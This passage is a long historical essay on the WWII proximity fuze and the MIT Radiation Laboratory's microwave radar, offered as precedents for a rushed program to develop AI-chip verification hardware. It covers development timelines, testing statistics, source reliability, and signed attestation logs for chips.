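# The Proximity Fuze and MIT Radiation Laboratory Radar as Precedents for a Crash Program on AI-Chip Verification

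## The two wartime programs and the AI-chip question

Between 1940 and 1945, American scientists and manufacturers took two new kinds of electronics from idea to use in the war. The proximity fuze was a radio device that fit in the nose of a shell, withstood being fired, and detonated the shell when it came close to an aircraft. Microwave radar let ships, aircraft and gun crews find targets in darkness and cloud with fairly compact equipment. Section T, a group of physicists under Merle Tuve, developed the fuze for gun shells and was based from 1942 at the new Applied Physics Laboratory of Johns Hopkins University. The MIT Radiation Laboratory, or Rad Lab, led the work on microwave radar.

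Some AI policy researchers want hardware that would let one government check how another uses its AI chips. Most of that hardware does not exist yet, and a government that wanted it soon would have to rush new electronics into production, as the United States did with the proximity fuze and radar.

### What the two devices did

An anti-aircraft shell does most of its damage with fragments, so it has to burst near the aircraft. A contact fuze goes off only when the shell strikes something, and a shell rarely strikes a small, fast aircraft. A timed fuze goes off after an interval set before firing, so someone has to predict how long the shell will take to reach a target that may turn in the meantime. Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963) put the burst range of a 5-inch shell at about 70 yards. A shell moving at 500 metres per second covers that distance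 in about an eighth of a second, so a timing error of that size can waste a well-aimed shot. Crews compensated by firing large numbers of shells. A proximity fuze removes the need to predict the time. It sends out radio waves and fires the charge when the echo from the target grows strong enough. The crew still has to aim well. In 1943, by Howeth's figures, the Navy fired about 9,100 proximity-fuzed and 27,200 time-fuzed 5-inch rounds at aircraft and credited the proximity rounds with 51 percent of the hits. If the timed rounds made all the other hits, a proximity-fuzed round was about three times as likely to score.

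Radar sends out radio waves and locates objects by their echoes. The narrower its beam, the better it can tell one direction from another. The beam's width in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. At a wavelength of 10 cm, an antenna 1 metre across gives a beam of about 0.1 radian, or 6 degrees. At 1.5 metres, a wavelength in use in 1940, the same beam needs an antenna 15 metres across, too large for any aircraft to carry. Engineers in several countries understood this before the war, but their best tubes gave far too little power at such short wavelengths. John Randall and Henry Boot of Birmingham University solved this in early 1940 with the cavity magnetron, a vacuum tube that produced kilowatts. According to IEEE AESS's *The History Column* (2019), inventors in France, Russia and Japan had arrived at cavity magnetrons earlier, but no one pursued the development.

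### NDRC, OSRD and the Tizard Mission

When France fell in June 1940, the American government had few ways to pay outside scientists for military research. On 12 June, Vannevar Bush, president of the Carnegie Institution, took President Roosevelt a one-page proposal to change that. The National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) was established on 27 June, with eight members and Bush as chair. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how the committee chose to contract research out to universities and firms rather than run its own laboratories, a radical step at the time. It began more than 200 contracts in its first year.

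The NDRC was only to show that a new device was practicable, then hand it to the Army or Navy to develop and manufacture. A year later, *Executive Order 8807* (Roosevelt, 1941) partly filled this gap by creating the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which took in the NDRC, added military medicine and covered development as well as research. Congress now supplied the money. Bush, as director, could contract with universities and industrial firms for "studies, experimental investigations, and reports".

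The armed services still did most of the bulk buying of finished equipment, which cost far more than developing it. OSRD spent about $536 million on research and development in total, by Gross and Sampat's count, while the services had bought over $3 billion worth of radar alone by 1945.

Britain, meanwhile, had secrets that its own factories were too busy to exploit. Sir Henry Tizard, who had overseen early British work on radar, led a mission to offer them to the Americans in exchange for theirs, and his team gathered in Washington on 12 September 1940, by the account in WETA's *The Tizard Mission* (2015). The mission brought technical data, blueprints and prototypes, among them a cavity magnetron. American industry took it up at once. Westholme Publishing, in its summary of a book on the mission, has Bell Telephone making the first thirty copies in October 1940 and puts the total by the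 end of the war at over a million. (That is a publisher's blurb, so the larger number deserves some caution.)

The mission did less for the fuze. Section T had started work in August, a month before the British arrived, and Howeth describes what they presented as a summary of unsatisfactory progress. In September 1945, however, the Ministry of Supply announced that the fuze was a British invention, and a newspaper report of the announcement, *Anti-Aircraft Fuse*, credited the Americans only with "greater industrial capacity". Both accounts are partly true. British researchers had designed a radio fuze and tried it on rockets, which accelerate gently, and the Americans made one that could survive being fired from a gun. The Rad Lab had its hardest component when it opened, while Section T still had to make its own, and this difference matters for a comparison with any later program.

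### Crash programs and their clocks

A crash program is a development effort that spends more money to finish sooner, by overlapping steps that would normally follow one another or running them in parallel. Normally, engineers finish the research before they design a product, test a small batch before they design for quantity, and only then equip a factory. Gross and Sampat call the wartime departure from this order the "telescoping of stages", a phrase they take from OSRD's official historian. Their clearest case is the program to make material for an atomic bomb. In 1942 the scientists in charge proposed pilot plants for all five methods under consideration before they had proved any of them. By some time in 1943 they had dropped two, and a crash program has to pay for such abandoned work.

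Serial time is the time taken by steps that must follow one another and that extra people or funds do not shorten. For example, engineers had to build a fuze before they could test it, and a ship or plane had to carry it to the Pacific before anyone could fire it there.

The Rad Lab also used "crash" in a narrower sense. Crash procurement meant building small batches by hand for combat while factories prepared for mass production.

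Popular accounts often give a single figure for how long a wartime device took. That figure may be the time from idea to working prototype, to first use in combat, or to mass production. Howeth's dates for the fuze make it possible to calculate each separately.

| Clock | What stopped it | Date | Months from August 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Fuzes from a pilot line, fired from a 5-inch gun; 52 percent worked | 29 January 1942 | 17 |
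| Combat | The cruiser USS Helena shot down a Japanese bomber | 5 January 1943 | 29 |
| Mass production | Manufacturers had delivered almost 2 million | End of 1943 | 40 |

So the same program took under a year and a half, or well over three years, depending on which milestone is used as the endpoint. Dating the milestones involves some judgement. If mass production means the 40,000 fuzes a day of late 1944, the figure is 52 months. The Navy also started work toward one milestone before reaching the previous one. It ordered pilot production straight after the January 1942 test, even though nearly half the fuzes had failed, and manufacture for the fleet began after a shipboard trial that August, months before any ship had used the fuze against an enemy.

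The starting date is just as open to choice. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance had been thinking about a fuze triggered by the heat of an aircraft engine for a decade before the war. Brittain (1985), in *The Magnetron and the Beginnings of the Microwave Age*, traces the magnetron back to 1916, when it was an unpromising alternative to another way of controlling vacuum tubes. Measured from those dates, neither program looks fast. August 1940 is a fair start for the American fuze because the NDRC set up Section T that month and the idea gained a customer. A naval officer, Captain Gilbert Hoover, put the requirement for an anti-aircraft radio fuze to the committee that same month, as the naval historian Allard records in *The Development of the Radio Proximity Fuze*.

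Radar is hard to fit into a table like this one because the Rad Lab supported work on more than 100 different systems, each with its own timeline. Even so, the times to reach different stages ranged widely. Research began at MIT on 10 November 1940, and by January, about two months later, the staff were testing a set from the roof. But a set that works on a roof is still far from ready for use in an aircraft, and Gross and Sampat say that much of the laboratory's effort shifted to engineering, production and deployment in 1943.

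### What a verification feature is

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor used to train or run large AI models. A verification feature is a function in such a chip, or in a device attached to it, that gives an outside party evidence of what the chip has been doing.

A chip can produce a signed record of its activity, which engineers call an attestation. The manufacturer places a secret number, the private key, inside the chip, where nobody should be able to read it. As the chip runs, a protected part of it logs details such as its hours of operation and a digital fingerprint of the program it ran. The chip then uses the key to compute a signature for that log. An inspector with the matching public key can confirm that this particular chip signed the log and that nobody has altered it since.

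The signature does not prove that the log was true when it was recorded, because that depends on the circuits that recorded it. Anyone who extracted the key from the chip could also forge any number of logs. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) identify protecting the key as the main security problem for a related feature, which lets a chip attest to its own location.

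Why would states want this? Suppose two governments agree that neither will train an AI model with more than a certain amount of computing. Each may see an advantage in cheating and suspect the other of seeing it too. Signed logs would let an inspector do something like an audit. A data center with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If the logs account for 7 million hours of permitted work, 200,000 remain unexplained, and if a forbidden training run needs 5 million, this data center cannot have carried it out alone. (It might have contributed to one spread over many sites, a difficulty that Scher and Thiergart take seriously.)

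Such evidence can also come from sources other than chips. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access, with inspectors who count chips and install cameras, can often substitute for missing technology. But a government may not want foreign inspectors among its most valuable computers, and evidence from the chip itself could reduce the access they need. Nearly all the approaches in Scher and Thiergart's survey, however, need years of research and development first. If an agreement came suddenly, that work would have to be done faster.

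### Three conditions for speed

Explanations of the wartime pace usually come down to parallel teams, government contracts and existing industrial capacity.

The fuze program is a good example of parallel teams. In the early months researchers studied acoustic, thermal, electrostatic, magnetic, photoelectric and radio designs, and for a while Section T and the National Bureau of Standards worked on the problem independently. Gross and Sampat find that teams across OSRD worked in parallel when a problem was very uncertain. Radar is a weaker example, since they describe it as a mostly sequential effort, concentrated in one laboratory and improved by repeated refinement, perhaps because the magnetron had already removed much of the uncertainty.

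The NDRC's contracting process let work start quickly. The NDRC could review a project within a week, and contractors almost always began on a letter of intent, weeks or months before the contract was signed. The Rad Lab was at work several months before MIT's contract was final. The agreements required contractors to investigate a problem and report on it, but let them choose the method.

American industry already included large makers of radio and telephone equipment, and vacuum tubes were already being made smaller for hearing aids. But Gross and Sampat, citing the Rad Lab's historian, Henry Guerlac, write that very few companies had the facilities and experience to make radar components, and that those few were busy with other war orders. The laboratory had to help many of its suppliers learn the work, so the industry that existed in 1940 is better described as a group of firms able to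 learn than as a set of production lines ready for use.

Allard explains Section T's speed differently. He credits it to giving the people who ran the technical work control over spending, and to having one organization oversee everything from basic research to pilot production and quality control. He contrasts this with Germany, which had capable scientists but often split important projects among competing groups. This complicates the usual list, which includes parallel teams, because competing groups are also parallel teams. If Allard is right, parallel work helped only where somebody had the authority to choose between the results. He was writing in the technical journal of the Applied Physics Laboratory, which is not a neutral source on Section T, and Gross and Sampat advise caution with the recollections of OSRD's own people for a similar reason. But his point about authority does not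 depend on favorable recollections of Tuve.

The conditions also affect different stages of a program. Quick contracts let work begin sooner, parallel teams mainly shorten the search for a working prototype, and factories largely determine how long it takes to get from a prototype to a million copies. The question for a crash program on AI-chip verification is therefore which of these conditions would exist today and which stages they could shorten.

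## Case history: the proximity fuze, 1940 to 1943

### How the fuze sensed an aircraft

Section T's fuze was a small radio transmitter and receiver in the nose of a shell, with five vacuum tubes, a battery and a chain of small explosive charges that set off the main one. One tube, the oscillator, produced a steady radio wave, and the metal body of the shell acted as the antenna. A nearby aircraft reflected a little of this wave, and the oscillator circuit picked up the echo while still transmitting.

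Because the shell and the aircraft were closing on each other, the echo returned at a slightly higher frequency than the outgoing wave, much as an approaching siren sounds higher. *Radio Proximity Fuze Design* (Hinman and Brunetti, 1946), a paper on the related fuzes for bombs and rockets, gives the difference as twice the closing speed divided by the wavelength. For a fuze transmitting at 200 MHz, a wavelength of 1.5 metres, and closing on an aircraft at 600 metres per second, the difference would be 2 × 600 / 1.5 = 800 Hz. Each time the gap shrinks by 0.75 metres, the round trip shrinks by one wavelength, and the echo goes from in step with the outgoing wave to out of step and back again. The combined signal therefore grows stronger and weaker 800 times a second. This rise and fall is the beat, and its frequency is low enough for an ordinary audio amplifier to handle.

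The amplifier raised the beat from a small fraction of a volt to several volts and passed it to a thyratron, a gas-filled tube that works as a switch. A thyratron carries no current until its input passes a set voltage, and then it carries a great deal. As the shell came nearer, the echo grew stronger, until the beat was large enough to close the switch. Rowland and Boyd (1953), in *VT Fuzes*, a chapter of the official history of the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, put this point at about 70 feet from the target. A charged capacitor then emptied itself through the thyratron into an electric detonator, which set off a second detonator and then the main charge. (Howeth's burst range of 70 yards is three times as far. He drew much of his account from Rowland and Boyd and may have turned their feet into yards, in which case a timed fuze had even less margin for error.)

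A good burst also depended on the aircraft's direction from the shell. A shell's fragments fly out mostly sideways, and the shell's own speed carries them somewhat forward, so the best moment to detonate is when the aircraft is almost alongside. Hinman and Brunetti put it at 15 to 30 degrees ahead of the perpendicular. Designers could use the beat frequency to pick this moment. As the shell draws level with the aircraft, the gap closes more slowly and the beat frequency falls in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the shell's path and the line to the target. In the example, it is 800 Hz at long range, 400 Hz when the aircraft is 30 degrees ahead of the perpendicular, and about 200 Hz at 15 degrees. An amplifier that responds most strongly between 200 and 400 Hz will tend to detonate the shell at the right angle.

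The fuze relied on known physics. According to a report written just after the war, in the Naval Historical Center's *Radio Proximity (VT) Fuzes*, the detecting circuits were simple enough to devise. Tuve held that every idea in the fuze was simple and widely known. According to *APL and the VT Fuze* (1962), a history in the laboratory's journal, he thought success depended on many practical details in the design of particular components. The hardest component was a vacuum tube that would still work after being fired from a gun.

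### Surviving the gun

Rowland and Boyd give the shell's acceleration at firing as 20,000 times gravity (20,000 g), which makes a one-gram part press on its mounting like a 20-kilogram weight. The grooves in the gun barrel also spin the shell at almost 500 turns a second (30,000 rpm). At distance r from the axis, the spin produces an acceleration of (2π × 500)² × r, which is about 99,000 metres per second squared, or 10,000 g, at 1 cm. The load from firing ends when the shell leaves the barrel, but the load from the spin lasts for the whole flight. The fuze's parts also had to fit into a space about the size of a pint milk bottle.

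This treatment can easily damage a vacuum tube. Inside the glass, a hot filament gives off electrons, and a grid of fine wire controls how many of them reach a metal plate. If the filament snaps or touches the grid, the tube fails and the shell is a dud. A filament that only vibrates can do more harm, because its movement varies the current through the tube and creates a false signal, which engineers call microphonics. If the frequency of this signal is close to that of a real beat, the amplifier cannot distinguish between them and the shell bursts early.

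Section T first tested how fragile ordinary tubes were. Late in 1940 its staff mounted commercial tubes in blocks and dropped them on concrete and armor plate, and many held up surprisingly well. Henry Porter, who took charge of the tube tests that autumn, remembered in *Recollections on the Development of Radio-Controlled Proximity Fuzes* (1983) hearing-aid tubes that were very strong in some directions, one of which withstood more than 20,000 g in a borrowed centrifuge.

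The real test of the vacuum tubes was to fire them from a gun. Tuve described the first shots in the American Institute of Physics interview *Merle Tuve* (1967). His staff could not get a gun, so they made one from steel tubing, bought black powder in Georgetown, and fired straight up from a friend's farm in Virginia. Then they listened for the thump, looked for the hole and dug up the shell. The vacuum tubes fired with black powder came back as ground glass. The group soon moved on to a 37-mm gun and better ways of measuring the shock. One was to put a small copper ball under a steel cylinder inside the shell and measure how much the cylinder flattened it.

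The staff dug up the remains to see which part had failed, and dealt with the failures one at a time. They embedded tubes and circuits in wax, and later in a hard plastic whose transparency let them see whether anything had shifted. Raymond Mindlin, a stress engineer who had just been studying the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, worked out how much acceleration a grid of a given shape and material could stand. He and James Van Allen also devised a tiny "mousetrap" spring for the filament, which Tuve credited with solving both breakage and microphonics.

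Small size also helped parts withstand acceleration. Hinman and Brunetti calculated that a part shrunk to a tenth in every dimension can stand ten times the acceleration, because its weight falls to a thousandth but the area of its supports only to a hundredth. Hearing-aid tubes were therefore a better starting point than their delicate looks suggest.

The tubes also had to perform well electrically. A Canadian company offered a tube designed for 75,000 g, and Porter's group could not damage it in the centrifuge or the 37-mm gun, but its electrical performance was poor. Other faults appeared only in a complete fuze. When Section T began firing whole fuzes at the Naval Proving Ground at Dahlgren, Virginia, in September 1941, many went off early. One cause was the oscillator tube's two filaments, whose vibrations combined to make a tone inside the amplifier's band. Switching to a tube with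 one filament fixed this. RCA worked on metal tubes in case the glass could not be made strong enough, but dropped them when better glass and mountings made them unnecessary.

### Battery and safety devices

The first fuzes ran on dry batteries, which weaken in storage. Rowland and Boyd put the batteries' shelf life at 12 months in good conditions and 3 months in the South Pacific, where the Navy most wanted the fuze. The only suitable battery was 2 inches across, so the Navy's 5-inch shell was the smallest that could hold the whole device.

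The National Carbon Company developed a battery that stayed inactive until the gun fired. It kept the liquid electrolyte in a glass capsule at the center of a stack of thin plates. The same two forces that threatened the tubes activated the battery. The shock of firing broke the glass, and the shell's spin threw the liquid outwards between the plates. The battery was supplying power by the time the shell had gone 400 or 500 yards. National Carbon had it ready for experiments by February 1942, but the Navy did not wait for it and kept a dry battery in the fleet's standard 5-inch fuze until about May 1944.

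A fuze that fires whenever something reflects its signal endangers the gun crew, because the first large object near it is their own ship. Section T therefore added several safeguards to keep the circuit from setting off the explosive too early. The battery stayed disconnected until the shock of firing closed its switches. An electrical delay gave the filaments time to warm up and the vibration time to die down. A clockwork device, adapted from an existing time fuze, then blocked the charge for another few tenths of a second, until the shell was clear of the ship. Later models replaced the clockwork with mercury, which short-circuited the detonator until the shell's spin forced it out of an inner chamber through a porous wall.

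*APL and the VT Fuze* gives the safety standard as no more than one burst near the muzzle in a million rounds. The Bureau of Ordnance was willing to accept fuzes even if half of them did not work. These standards were consistent, because a dud wastes a shell while a burst at the muzzle can kill the people who fired it. A few dozen shots can show that about half of a group of fuzes work, but showing by firing alone, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than one in a million is dangerous would take about 3 million shots without an accident. Section T instead tested the safety parts separately. Its inspectors spun sample mercury switches as fast as a real shell spins, timed how long the mercury took to move, handled the switches roughly and then X-rayed them.

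### Choosing a sensing method

In August 1940 the Navy left open how the fuze should detect an aircraft. Tuve divided the problem into eight numbered tasks, T-1 to T-8, and put one person in charge of each. Lawrence Hafstad took the photoelectric fuze and Richard Roberts the radio fuze, while others tried sound, electric charge and a command sent from the ground. Rugged tubes and power supplies were separate tasks. Pursuing several methods at once took less extra effort than it might seem, because a photoelectric fuze also needed an amplifier, a thyratron and a battery that could survive firing. Most of what Porter's group learned about tubes would have been useful whichever method was chosen.

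For the first few months the photoelectric fuze received the most attention, because it looked easier. Sharpe's *Optical and Magnetic Proximity Fuzes* describes a later version for rockets. A ring-shaped lens around the nose gathered light from a narrow band on all sides and focused it on a photocell. An aircraft entering the band changed the amount of light. The amplifier responded only to sudden changes, so it ignored the sky slowly brightening during the day. Section T's contractors had nearly completed such a fuze for shells by the late spring of 1941. Early photocells could not withstand the shell's spin. Further research fixed that, but the fuze still needed daylight, and the Navy also had to defend its ships at night.

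A radio fuze could rely on a transmitter on the ground, which would either illuminate the target so that the shell needed only a receiver, or send pulses to trigger the fuze. Section T chose a self-contained fuze, which needed a transmitter in every shell but no outside help. According to the Naval Historical Center's report, the section had dropped the other sensing methods by the spring of 1941, though Porter remembered people still working on electric charge and ground command in June. By either account, the choice took about nine months. The section made it before any complete radio fuze had worked in flight, relying on separate tests of tubes and circuits.

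Work on the photoelectric fuze continued elsewhere as a backup to the radio fuze. Bell Laboratories took up a version for the Army's 4.5-inch rocket in 1942, and Western Electric manufactured it in large quantities. The government ended photoelectric work only in October 1943, once it was clear that radio fuzes could meet every requirement.

### Dividing the work with the Bureau of Standards

The National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, had joined the project late in 1940. It and Section T worked independently for the first few months, then divided the work. Section T kept fuzes for gun shells, under the Navy, and the Bureau took fuzes for weapons that do not spin (bombs, rockets and mortar shells), under the Army. Hinman and Brunetti date the division to the spring of 1941, and Rowland and Boyd to July. Some accounts give 1942, perhaps because Section T left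 the NDRC that year. Johns Hopkins signed its contract to run the project on 10 March 1942, and the Applied Physics Laboratory opened in a converted garage in Silver Spring, Maryland, in May.

The work was divided along engineering lines. A bomb lacks the spin needed to drive a liquid battery or a mercury switch, so the Bureau's engineers used the air rushing past its nose to turn a small propeller and generator, at speeds that could approach 100,000 rpm. The propeller also drove gears that connected the detonator only after the bomb had fallen a set distance. The shocks were also smaller, at about 1,000 g for the 4.5-inch rocket and up to 10,000 g for a mortar shell. NDRC's *Radio Proximity Fuzes for Bombs and Rockets* (1942) lists three bomb fuzes and two rocket fuzes by the end of May 1942, and describes field tests in which a puff of smoke marked when each one worked.

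After the division, the two groups worked on different problems instead of racing to solve the same one, but they had some parts in common and went on sharing what they could. Section T had begun the work with tube manufacturers on toughening hearing-aid tubes, and the Bureau went to the same companies for tubes that made less electrical noise under vibration.

### Test firing and the 52 percent result

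Section T relied on firing tests. At the end of April 1941, its staff put a working oscillator in a 37-mm shell and heard its signal on a radio receiver throughout the flight. By June they had a complete circuit small enough for a fuze. Porter described an early trial of ten fuzes at Dahlgren in which some did nothing, a few burst too soon, and one burst just above the water, as intended. He took that single burst as proof that the fuze was feasible. It showed that all the parts could work together once, but left open whether the Navy could rely on the fuze.

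Firing became far more frequent as the program grew. At the program's height, by Porter's account, crews often fired and recovered more than 600 rounds a day, and on their best day they recovered 770 of 785. Some crews fired into two fields while others dug up shells in two more. Testers used groups of 5 to 20 rounds to try out an idea and 20 to 100 to measure a success rate. If half the fuzes in a large supply work, the success rate measured from a sample of 20 will typically be off by about 11 percentage points, and from a sample of 100 by about 5. Small groups could therefore reveal a gross fault but not a modest improvement.

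The time between tests mattered as much as the number of rounds. Porter recalled that Section T could examine a recovered batch, decide on a change and telephone the Crosley Corporation, the radio manufacturer building the fuzes. Crosley would make new fuzes the next day and ship them to Washington for firing, completing the cycle in two days. He was describing the busiest period, when much of the firing was to check factory output, so testing was certainly slower in 1941. Rowland and Boyd call that year's tests of complete fuzes intermittent.

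In the decisive test, on 29 January 1942, Section T fired fuzes from a pilot assembly line in standard 5-inch shells, on a 5-mile flight that ended over water. The echo from the water was supposed to trigger each fuze as its shell neared the surface, and 52 percent worked. This met the Bureau of Ordnance's 50 percent standard for acceptance, and the Bureau told Crosley to start pilot production at once.

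This pass was limited evidence that the fuze worked. Rowland and Boyd give the percentage without the number of rounds. If Section T fired 50, the true success rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 38 to 65 percent. The sea is also an easier target than an aircraft. Hinman and Brunetti give working distances of up to several hundred feet over the ground and only 70 feet against aircraft. The test showed that about half the fuzes could survive the gun and a long flight and then respond to an echo, but it could not show that a fuze would burst in the right place beside an aircraft.

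### Why half was enough

An anti-aircraft gun fires many shells at the same target. If each fuze works with probability 0.52 and failures are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 77 percent with two shells and about 95 percent with four (1 − 0.48⁴). Some of the shells must still pass close to the aircraft, as with any fuze.

The alternative was a time fuze, which nearly always went off but often in the wrong place. Against fast aircraft, a proximity fuze that worked 52 percent of the time was still better, because among shells that passed within range, time fuzes burst at the right moment far less often than that. Raising reliability from 52 to 70 percent would give the same number of working fuzes from about a quarter fewer shells, but this was not worth a long wait, because ships would have no proximity fuzes in the meantime. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on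 naval weapons, one of the rules Tuve posted for his staff was "Shoot at an 80 percent job; we can't afford perfection."

This arithmetic assumes that shells fail independently. If 52 percent of batches worked perfectly and the rest not at all, and a gun drew all its shells from one batch, the average would still be 52 percent, but firing four shells would be no more likely to produce a working fuze than firing one. Porter remembered runs of failures caused by brittle glass, and by oversized welding tabs that a factory had put on filaments to make them easier to see. Dry batteries stored for the same months in the same hot magazine would also tend to fail together. The Navy guarded against such failures by continuing to test samples. In October 1942 it flew a tenth of each day's fuzes from the depot at Mare Island, California, across the country to Dahlgren for firing.

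### From Parris Island to the Helena

In April 1942 Section T tested the fuze at the Marine base at Parris Island by firing 5-inch shells past a full-size plane hung from a balloon. The fuzes went off, but the bursts seemed to come slightly behind the target. The shells were filled with black powder, which is slow to build up enough pressure to break the casing. After measuring this delay, the engineers concluded that the fuzes had fired in the right place. Researchers at the University of Michigan had reached the same conclusion with small models. In another test over water a few months later, 70 percent of a group of factory-made fuzes worked.

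The first trial from a ship followed on 12 August. The new cruiser USS Cleveland, in Chesapeake Bay with a largely inexperienced crew, fired at radio-controlled planes making evasive turns. The trial was planned for two days, but the ship shot down all three available drones on the first with four bursts, according to both Rowland and Boyd and Howeth, who was aboard. The count of bursts leaves out duds, but many retellings treat it as the number of shells fired. If 70 percent of the fuzes worked, four bursts would have taken about six rounds. That would fit Porter's memory of fewer than a dozen fuzes, though he also recalled the firing continuing into a second morning. NavWeaps gives five shells and adds that nobody had hit one of the squadron's drones before.

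Three drones are a small sample, and no ship fired time fuzes at the same targets that day for comparison. Still, the drone test was far stronger evidence than the January test that the fuze worked under something like battle conditions. Full production began in September.

By mid-November the depot at Mare Island had 5,000 finished rounds. Commander William Parsons, the Navy's representative with Section T, took them to the Pacific with three of the laboratory's scientists, who had become naval officers for the purpose. The shells went by air to Hawaii and by ship to New Caledonia. The scientists trained the crews of the carriers Enterprise and Saratoga and the cruiser Helena. The area was fairly quiet, so everyone then had to wait for an attack.

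On 5 January 1943, four Japanese dive bombers struck a task force near Guadalcanal, and one of them flew past the Helena on its way out. The pilot had leveled off and was not dodging, presumably because American fire had seldom been dangerous at that distance, according to Invention & Technology's *Deadly Accuracy*. A proximity burst from the ship's second salvo set the plane on fire and it crashed. Parsons, quoted in Defense Media Network's *The Creation of the Proximity Fuze*, counted two rounds, while Carnegie Science gives five. Either way, the crash shows that the fuze worked in combat, but a single bomber on a straight course is very little evidence of how well it worked. The Navy's comparison of thousands of rounds over the rest of 1943 is much better evidence of that.

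### Where the 29 months went

The dates between the founding of Section T and the first use in combat show what the program was waiting for at each point.

| Milestone | Date | Months from August 1940 | What remained before the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator heard throughout a flight | End of April 1941 | 8 | A complete circuit small enough for a fuze |
| Complete fuze worked at the end of a flight | September 1941 | 13 | Curing early bursts |
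| 52 percent worked over water | 29 January 1942 | 17 | A safety clock and tests against aircraft |
| USS Cleveland | 12 August 1942 | 24 | Factory output and a stock of shells |
| 5,000 rounds at Mare Island | Mid-November 1942 | 27 | Shipping, training and an enemy attack |
| USS Helena | 5 January 1943 | 29 | |

Most of the year between the prototype and combat went on testing and safety. The Naval Historical Center's report says that a satisfactory safety clock did not exist until the middle of 1942 and that plans for the ship trial followed its completion. The last essential part was therefore a clockwork device of a kind fuze makers had understood for years, and the trial might have come sooner if it had been ready in January. Building up the first stock then took three months, and the journey, training and waiting took another seven weeks, which more physicists would not have shortened.

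Adapting the first fuze to a second shell was also slow. In the summer of 1942 Section T began modifying it for a slightly narrower British naval shell. The circuit and the tubes already worked, yet satisfactory production did not begin until September 1943, after an emergency effort that started in May. The wax holding the oscillator softened in hot weather. The safety device failed at the shell's actual spin because engineers had tested it only at higher speeds. Air friction melted a soldered joint in the nose, which engineers fixed with a coating of wax. The same joint melted in a new American fuze in 1944, when a wax coating was not practical. Much of the work was specific to one gun and one shell, so solving the general problem saved less time than one might expect.

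### What participants' accounts can establish

Nearly all of this history comes from people who took part or the organizations they worked for. The accounts also draw on one another. Howeth cites Rowland and Boyd for most of his chapter, and *APL and the VT Fuze* quotes their description of the device at length, so when the three agree, the information often comes from a single source.

These accounts are most reliable on matters that left a record at the time, such as contracts, formal tests and deliveries, and less reliable where they depend on memory. Tuve, speaking 25 years later, thought the Parris Island test took place around May 1941, almost a year too early. Porter credited the Helena with two planes. He also wrote that nobody traced any premature detonations or accidents to the fuze, whereas the Naval Historical Center's report, written just after the war, calls early bursts more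 common than desirable. He may have meant only bursts that endangered a crew. He also recalled Parsons telling him that each day's delay meant 150 more deaths, or about 55,000 a year. The figure is good evidence of the pressure people in the laboratory felt, but not of how many deaths a delay would have caused.

Participants are also poorly placed to judge why the program was fast. Tuve thought it was because he invited people to contribute instead of giving them orders. Allard, who relied heavily on interviews with participants, stressed control over money and the whole chain of work. Both may be right, but their explanations rest on a single program that succeeded. If it had failed, historians might now cite the same practices as reasons for the failure.

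The Bureau of Standards' radio fuzes provide a partial comparison within the program. They faced gentler forces than the gun fuze and were already in field tests in May 1942, before the Cleveland had fired a shot. But NavWeaps describes their use on bombs only in 1945, long after the gun fuze reached the fleet. If technical difficulty had set the pace, the bomb fuzes should have entered service first. One likely reason they didn't is the Navy's priority for shells. Another is the ban on using the fuze where an enemy might recover a dud, which ruled out most bombing targets. The dates alone don't show which reason mattered more.

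## Case history: microwave radar at the MIT Radiation Laboratory

### What the magnetron changed

Unlike Section T, the Rad Lab started with its hardest component, the cavity magnetron, already working. The best American source of 10-cm waves, a tube called the klystron, gave about one watt. In a test at Bell Laboratories, the British magnetron gave about 15 kilowatts. (Hackaday's *Remembering the MIT Radiation Laboratory* (2022) dates the test to 6 October 1940 and puts the power at over 10 kilowatts, which would still be a ten-thousandfold improvement.)

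The magnetron's 15,000-fold advantage in power over the klystron increased radar range by a much smaller factor, but the gain was still decisive. A radio wave spreads out on its way to the target, and the echo spreads out again on its way back, so the echo's strength falls with the fourth power of the distance. Range therefore grows only with the fourth root of the power, and the fourth root of 15,000 is about 11. If a klystron set could just detect an aircraft at 1 mile, an otherwise identical magnetron set could detect it at 11 miles.

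The Army had already tried microwave radar without such a tube. In the early 1930s Major William Blair, who directed the Signal Corps laboratory at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey, concentrated its work on microwaves because he thought anti-aircraft guns needed narrow beams. His staff detected ships at 3,000 feet and vehicles at 250 feet. By 1936 the Army had given up on microwaves and reluctantly adopted the Navy's longer-wave methods.

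The magnetron is a copper block with a central hole and a ring of smaller cavities around it. A cathode running through the hole gives off electrons. A high voltage pulls the electrons outward and a magnet bends their paths, so they sweep past the openings of the cavities. This makes the cavities oscillate electrically, much as air blown across the top of a bottle makes a note. The size of the cavities determines the wavelength, so a workshop could reproduce it by machining the copper accurately. That probably helped American firms copy the tube within weeks.

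The laboratory needed much more than a copied magnetron to build a radar. According to *Radar*, the U.S. government's official 1945 account by the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy, a set sends a pulse lasting about a millionth of a second, then listens for a few thousandths of a second before sending the next. An echo from 1,000 yards away arrives after six millionths of a second. The laboratory therefore needed circuits to drive the magnetron in such short bursts, a receiver that worked at 10 cm, and a display that could show timing differences of a millionth of a second. Nobody in the United States had built a microwave radar, although British researchers had used the magnetron to track aircraft by August 1940. One of them, Edward Bowen, stayed on to advise the Americans.

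### A laboratory in a few weeks

The NDRC had chosen microwaves before it knew about the magnetron. Its Microwave Committee began work in July 1940 under Alfred Loomis, a lawyer turned physicist with a private laboratory. Loomis did not want to duplicate the work the Army and Navy were already doing on longer waves, according to Karl Compton, the president of MIT and head of the NDRC division that included the committee. Compton gave this explanation in an introductory note to Henney's *Index* (1953), the last volume of the Rad Lab's technical series.

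In October the committee and its British visitors settled on three projects. The most urgent was a 10-cm radar that would let a night fighter find a bomber. The others were a radar to aim anti-aircraft guns and a long-range navigation system.

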